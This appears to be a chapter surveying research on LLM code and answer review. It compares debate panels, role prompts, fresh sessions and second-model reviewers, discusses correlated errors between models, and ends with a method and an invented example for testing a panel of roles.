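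Debate without roles often beats a single answer, but so does a simple vote over several answers. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared debate with voting, then added roles. They tested 23 open models, most with fewer than 35 billion parameters. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, producing nine answers, so the fair comparison was a majority vote over nine separate answers.

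To choose the roles, the team wrote 50 personas and measured how far apart they were in each model's internal activity. For every model, they picked the three most distinct personas, the three most similar and nine sets in between. The table shows average accuracy on three of the five tasks, with 100 questions each. The last column gives the scores for debate without roles minus the reported losses.

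| | One answer | Vote over nine answers | Debate, no roles | Debate, most distinct roles | Debate, most similar roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 87.9% | 91.0% | 91.2% | 88.5% | 86.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 69.9% | 76.8% | 76.5% | 75.2% | 72.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 80.6% | 78.3% | 73.9% | 71.0% |

Adding roles lowered the panel's accuracy on all three tasks. The most distinct roles lowered it least, but the panel still did better with no roles, so this doesn't show that a panel needs different viewpoints. With the most similar roles, the panel was less accurate than a single answer on two of the tasks.

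More distinct roles also didn't make the copies' first answers differ more often. Within a given model and task, the correlation between role distance and disagreement averaged −0.01. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that any persona takes up some of a small model's capacity, but that distinct personas at least make the resulting errors differ more between copies, so a vote can remove more of them. The second part is hard to reconcile with the finding that the copies didn't disagree more.

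These results don't transfer directly to expert roles, because all the tested roles came from a deliberately extreme set that included a pirate captain and a Zen master who speaks in riddles. A few were closer to real reviewers, such as an industrial safety inspector who looks for "catastrophic single points of failure". The team wrote 50 ordinary professional styles, such as a "meticulous analyst", but used them only in early calibration. The harm was smaller in more capable models. In the largest, Llama 4 Scout, the most distinct roles beat the vote over nine answers by 4 points on MMLU and 2 on CommonsenseQA, but 100 questions per task are too few to establish gains of that size.

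The debates without roles corrected errors. Across the study, answers changed from wrong to right nearly twice as often as from right to wrong. But voting over separate answers was about as accurate or better, and debate used 3.4 times as many tokens, mainly because each copy had to reread the others' answers.

### A panel with jobs instead of titles

Members of a panel can also have different jobs. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested such a panel, which they call a Tribunal. One copy of a model quotes evidence for or against a claim, and a second quotes counter-evidence and missing qualifications. A third judges what each quotation establishes, without being told which side it was meant to support. Ordinary software checks that the quotations are real and derives the verdict from those that remain.

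The Tribunal gave the right verdict on 164 of 300 claims when the same small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, filled every role. A single judge got 186 right. A vote over five readings by the same judge, which differed only in the order of the evidence, got 196 right with roughly the same number of tokens as the Tribunal.

Much of the Tribunal's deficit came from abstaining on 132 claims, 63 of which the single judge had got right. When the Tribunal did decide, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the single judge's definite verdicts. The rules also made it almost impossible for the Tribunal to report that evidence conflicted, which was the right answer for 45 claims. When Pavlíček and colleagues used the Tribunal's verdict where it had one and the judge's everywhere else, this got 195 claims right, almost the same as the vote.

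In an earlier test where the same model also had to search for evidence, the Tribunal reached a verdict on 50 of 100 claims and was wrong about 22. The single judge was wrong about all 22, and about only 3 of the other 28. The correlation between their errors (φ) was about 0.89, so even a panel with separate jobs and checked quotations repeated the single judge's errors.

### Two panels that did better with roles

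*ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an early study of debate panels, is often cited for the claim that a panel needs different roles. It had copies of ChatGPT judge which of two chatbot answers to a question was better and compared their verdicts with those of human raters. Unlike many later studies, it also tested identical copies. A single copy agreed with the human raters on 53.8% of questions, two copies with the same role also on 53.8%, and two copies with different roles on 60.0%.

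The test had only 80 questions, so the gain from different roles amounts to five questions. Chan and colleagues also set the temperature to 0, so two copies with the same prompt would tend to say the same thing. This puts identical copies at a disadvantage, and a fairer comparison would let their answers vary. With GPT-4, different roles gained two questions over a single copy, but they report no test of identical GPT-4 copies. Longer discussions brought no clear improvement.

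*Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) gives more recent evidence in favour of roles. Models in different roles judged how similar stories were, and a majority vote beat nearly every single role. One group of roles scored lower individually than another but higher when its members voted, as one would expect if the weaker group made more varied mistakes. The best eight roles scored 82.0% on the examples used to choose them but only 70.5% on new ones, about the same as the vote over all the roles.

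The most relevant panel for security review is VulTrial, a mock court in which a security researcher accuses a piece of code, its author defends it, a moderator summarises the arguments and a review board decides. In *Let the Trial Begin*, Widyasari, Ang and colleagues (2025) tested it on 435 pairs of very similar functions, one vulnerable and one not. With GPT-4o, the court judged both functions correctly in 18.6% of pairs, compared with 9.2% for a single call.

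The hit and false-alarm rates, calculated here from the published pair results, are much less impressive. GPTLens is an earlier panel in which two auditors list possible flaws and a critic scores them.

| GPT-4o | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 19% | 17% | 0.10 | +0.92 |
| GPTLens | 66% | 62% | 0.10 | −0.35 |
| VulTrial | 60% | 53% | 0.18 | −0.16 |

Most of the change comes from a lower threshold for flagging functions. Getting both functions in a pair right requires giving them different verdicts. The single call labelled nearly every function safe, so its verdicts rarely differed within a pair. The court flagged about half of all functions, so its verdicts differed much more often. When the two verdicts did differ, they were correct in 58% of pairs for the single call and 62% for the court, compared with 50% from guessing. The rise in d′ is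 well within the margin of error of about ±0.2. With GPT-3.5, d′ was 0.04 for both.

Widyasari and colleagues also removed members from a version of the court with a specially trained moderator, to see which ones mattered. Without the code author, the hit rate rose from 57% to 78% and the false-alarm rate from 47% to 74%, so the author's defence mainly made the court less likely to convict. Removing the moderator appeared to cut the share of fully correct pairs from 22.1% to 7.4%. But all four figures published for the court without a moderator are identical to those for a different experiment, in which three members had extra training, so one set may be a copying error.

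The study didn't compare the court with a vote among the same number of identical copies, or with a single prompt that told GPT-4o to flag code more readily.

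## What adds detection when one model reviews its own work

Giving a model a new job title is one way to change how it checks code it has just written. A developer can also start a fresh session, so that the model sees the code without the conversation that produced it. The developer can also give the reviewer information it lacked before, or have a different model do the review.

### A fresh session

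A fresh session can make a model better at telling good work from bad. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge their own actions, including patches for real software bugs. A model rated each patch's correctness from 0 to 10, either in the conversation where it had written the patch or in a new one with the same patch in the user's message. The software's tests showed which patches worked.

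In a new conversation, GPT-5 rated a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen failing one 99% of the time. The figure fell to 92% when GPT-5 rated the patch one turn after writing it, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in the same response. This measure uses no cut-off, so a change of threshold alone can't explain the drop. Under the bell-curve model, d′ would fall from about 3.3 to 2.0 and 1.7. In the conversation where it had written the patches, GPT-5 raised its ratings of failing patches more than its ratings of working ones.

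Telling a model explicitly that it had written the patch had little effect. The bias came from the patch's place in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had actually just written the patch. More reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. A team that tests a model's reviews on other people's code may therefore overestimate how well it will review its own code.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found a similar gap in 14 open models without special training in reasoning. Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. On average, the models' success rate at correcting the error was 64.5% lower when it was in their own answer. At that average, a model that corrects 80 of 100 errors in a user's message would correct only about 28 of the same errors in its own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89.3%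 of the gap, without a role prompt or a new session.

Those errors were artificial. Tsui took mistakes that models had made naturally and failed to correct, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A fresh session evidently can't help much if the model doesn't recognise the mistake in anyone's work.

*Cross-Context Review* found no clear advantage for a fresh session over a single self-review. Claude Opus 4.6 looked for planted errors in programs and documents, and its F1 score was 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the session that had produced the work, a difference that could be due to chance. A second review in the same session lowered the score to 21.7%, significantly worse than in a fresh session. Claude had planted the errors in separate sessions, so the reviewer had not made them while writing. That may explain why the fresh session helped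 less than in the study by Khullar and colleagues.

### Information the reviewer lacks

The two lines of the billing function don't show whether another part of the program checks who owns an invoice. A model in the role of a security researcher can flag a possible missing check, but it can't confirm that it's missing without the code that calls the function.

*Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (Sun, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of such information on 1,438 changes to Go programs. A model commented on each change, and a second model revised the code to follow each comment. A review succeeded if at least one comment led to exactly the revision the human developers had made. The human reviewers' own comments passed this strict test only 36.09% of the time.

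| Review | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Only the most important issue | 17.15% |
| All issues | 21.83% |
| All issues, with related code | 25.59% |
| All issues, lists with and without related code combined | 28.00% |

Asking for all issues gave the model about three chances per change instead of one, so the first gain doesn't show better detection. The related code did give the model new information. In one example, a change used an outdated version of a programming interface. The model suggested a generic safety check when it saw only the change, but it pointed out the mismatch when it also saw a file from the same project that used the newer version, which it could not have learned from a job title.

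Success did not improve when Sun and colleagues added definitions and uses from elsewhere in the program to the best combination of related code. Combining the lists of comments raised success by another 2.41 points, which suggests that related code had distracted the model from some problems, although a second attempt would probably have found a few more anyway. The combined list averaged 7.2 comments per change. Removing comments that led to no revision, or to the same revision as another comment, cut the average to 3.1 with almost no loss.

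The information also has to be relevant. In an error analysis, *AACR-Bench* (2026) found that when search software retrieved the wrong code, models reliably caught only problems visible in the code change itself, such as spelling and style errors. The paper recommends agents that look up code as they need it.

### A second model

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested whether another model finds errors that the first one misses. The 30 test items came from Song's *Cross-Context Review* and were Python programs, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 had written them all, and each contained five planted errors. Song compared ten kinds of review, running each 90 times. Claude was the reviewer in four kinds, and GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash was the reviewer in the other six.

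One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), compared with 64 (42.7%) for two fresh reviews by Claude. The margin of error on this 14-point gain runs from 6.7 to 22.0 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, covering 76 of 145 errors compared with 82 on the 29 items without a failed review. The 4.1-point difference could be chance (margin −2.1 to +10.3). GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was better at reviewing these items, not because it was a different model. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised coverage by only 1.3 points, to 58.0%.

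Song also measured the overlap between pairs of reviews, meaning the errors that appeared in both as a share of those that appeared in at least one. Two reviews by the same model overlapped by 52% to 62% on average. Reviews by Claude and another model overlapped by 37% to 46%. Claude's reviews in a fresh session and in the original session overlapped by 60%, so changing the session seems to have barely affected which errors Claude found.

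Lower overlap can mean that two models find different errors, but it can also mean that one review finds fewer. If one review finds 56 errors and another finds 29 of the same ones, the overlap is 52%, although the second review adds nothing. Claude's fresh runs varied that much, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors.

The study's records are weak. Claude's reviews survive only as transcribed summaries. Song excluded one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, and could not verify the other runs. A program matched findings to the planted errors, and nobody checked the matches by hand. It could count a finding that was on the right line but described a different problem. The main comparison also used the best runs. Across all runs, mixed pairs covered 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews covered 30.0% to 42.7%.

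The study didn't test expert roles in its main experiment. One condition used a "sub-agent", but this was Claude in a new session with the user's original request added and no assigned profession. A small side study came closer, with three models auditing two software libraries from the perspectives of an attacker, a defender and an architect. One model's findings from different perspectives overlapped by 23% on average, and different models' findings from the same perspective overlapped by 15%. But Song didn't confirm that the findings were real defects, and reported no reruns with the same perspective, so the low overlap between perspectives could be mostly ordinary variation between runs.

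Song also reanalysed published results from an older test with 649 wrong responses and 251 correct ones. A mixed pair of models caught only 0.5 percentage points more of the wrong responses than a same-model pair (margin −1.2 to +2.2). Within each part of the test, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate moved in the same direction, as they would if changing the model had mainly changed the threshold for flagging a response as wrong.

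### When the second model is weaker

Review by a different model can also make good work worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming problems, then review their own and each other's programs. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return either the original program or a corrected version. Every reviewer's prompt began "You are an expert code reviewer", so the role can't explain the differences between reviewers.

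| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 fixed, 13 broken) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% (26 fixed, 5 broken) | 84.5% (21 fixed, 6 broken) |

The percentages are the share of programs that passed hidden tests. Claude's review of GPT-5.5's programs brought a net gain of 21, compared with 15 when GPT-5.5 reviewed its own. Self-review therefore achieved most of the improvement at about half the added cost ($0.12 per problem instead of $0.25).

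When a reviewer breaks a working program, the error resembles a false alarm. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced Claude's correct method for finding a median with one that failed. The instruction to return a program may have encouraged such rewrites, since the reviewer never had to decide first whether the program needed changing. Some fixes also didn't involve noticing a bug. In one, the reviewer only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test software from reading the program.

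In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found a broader advantage to using a different model as the checker. They had 37 open models check answers to nine sets of problems, and calculated how much accuracy would rise if a system kept only the answers that the checker accepted. The gain was largest when the checker came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked its own answers. The more similar two models' answers were, the more likely one was to accept the other's mistakes.

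Self-review helped least in newer models trained to reason, perhaps because they already check their work as they go. Signs of checking appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers, compared with 1% to 2% of answers from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Self-review also helped more with mathematics and logic than with factual questions, where verifying an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

### Different companies, similar mistakes

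Using models from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. The panel of nine judges from seven model families was worth only about two independent votes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices would match 33% of the time. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

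Some of that agreement may come from the questions. A tempting wrong option attracts many models, and if the answer key is wrong, the best models will agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong. The 60% figure also covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often one model catches what the other misses. Coverage in a review depends on that rate.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that comes closer to this. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if they were unrelated but equally accurate:

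similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

On the similarity measure used by Goel and colleagues, 0 means that models agree no more than unrelated ones would, and 1 means complete agreement. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones were more similar to one another, even though the comparison included only pairs from different developers. If the trend continues, a second model will add less to detection just as people rely more on models to find mistakes.

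Across nine judges, models also gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after an adjustment for accuracy. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions. Goel and colleagues note that these are correlations and that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions. Open-ended reviews leave more room for models to differ. In the tests on production code, for example, one vulnerability in seven was found by only one model.

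### When role-prompted copies make sense

Copies of one model with different roles are easy to set up. Unlike a second model, they don't require a second supplier or sending code to another company. Reruns have the same advantages, and nobody has to write roles for them. Roles are worth writing only if the copies find more problems than the same number of reruns, or find as many with fewer false alarms.

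A better reason to use several prompts is to divide a large search. In its documentation for Code Review, a commercial tool, Anthropic describes agents that examine a code change in parallel. Each looks for a different class of issue, an assignment that resembles part of a checklist more than a job title. A further step checks their findings against how the code behaves, to remove false alarms.

According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the share of the company's code changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% with this system. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect, though they may not have marked every finding they disagreed with. A review costs $15 to $25 on average. Anthropic doesn't report how many bugs the system missed or compare it with repeated runs of one general reviewer, so the benefit of dividing the search is unknown.

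Dividing the work should help when a change is too large for one call to examine closely and each call has something different to check. A two-line function is too small to divide. The team also needs a reviewer for problems that no single assignment covers, such as a permission check that each of two components leaves to the other.

A team might also use copies with different thresholds. Suppose one copy flags anything doubtful and another flags only clear defects. If both rank files in the same order, the second copy finds nothing new, but the pair sorts the files into three groups. The team can block files that both copies flag, have an engineer look briefly at those that only the first flags, and let the rest through.

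For this to work, the team must measure each copy's hit and false-alarm rates on labelled files, and do so again whenever the model changes. The copies also need explicit instructions, since "cautious" and "bold" had no consistent effect in the triage study. If the model can give a useful suspicion score, one call with two cut-offs would produce the same three groups.

### How to test a panel of roles

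A fair test has to separate the effect of the roles from the effects of extra calls and of the checklists that the roles imply. Suppose a team is considering a panel made up of a security researcher, a privacy lawyer and a reliability engineer. It can compare four panels, each with three calls:

| | No checklist | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| **No role** | Three reruns of the plain prompt | Three calls, each with one profession's checklist |
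| **Role** | Three roles | Three roles, each with its own checklist |

People who know the three fields should write the checklists before anyone sees the results. The job titles are worth keeping only if adding them to the checklists improves the results.

The team should pair each file containing a planted defect with a repaired version, and start every call in a fresh session with the same code, settings and report format. Someone who doesn't know which panel produced a report should check whether it names the planted defect. The team should run each panel several times, and compare tokens as well as calls if some prompts are much longer. If a second model is available, the team should add a fifth panel that includes it and another panel that only reruns that model. Otherwise, the team could mistake the effect of a stronger second model for a benefit of diversity.

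The following results are invented. They cover 100 files with one defect each and 100 repaired versions. A panel consists of three calls and flags a file if any of them does. The last column assumes that 10% of files in ordinary use have a defect.

| | Defects found | Sound files flagged | d′ | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plain review | 50 | 10 | 1.28 | 36% |
| Three plain reruns | 62 | 16 | 1.30 | 30% |
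| Three roles | 65 | 24 | 1.09 | 23% |

The panel of roles finds 15 more defects than a single review. Three reruns without roles find 12 more, so the roles themselves account for only 3 of the 15.

The panel with roles gains those 3 points but also raises 8 more false alarms than the reruns. Under the bell-curve model, if the panel of reruns flagged files readily enough to also flag 24 defect-free ones, it would find about 72 defects, so by that comparison the roles made the panel worse.

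A gain of 3 defects in 100 is too small to trust from a single test. Suppose the roles catch 8 defects that the reruns miss, and the reruns catch 5 that the roles miss. If the two panels were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large 58% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 3 points, the team would need about 1,100 defects. With 100 defects, the true gain would have to be about 10 points for the team to have the same chance of detecting it.
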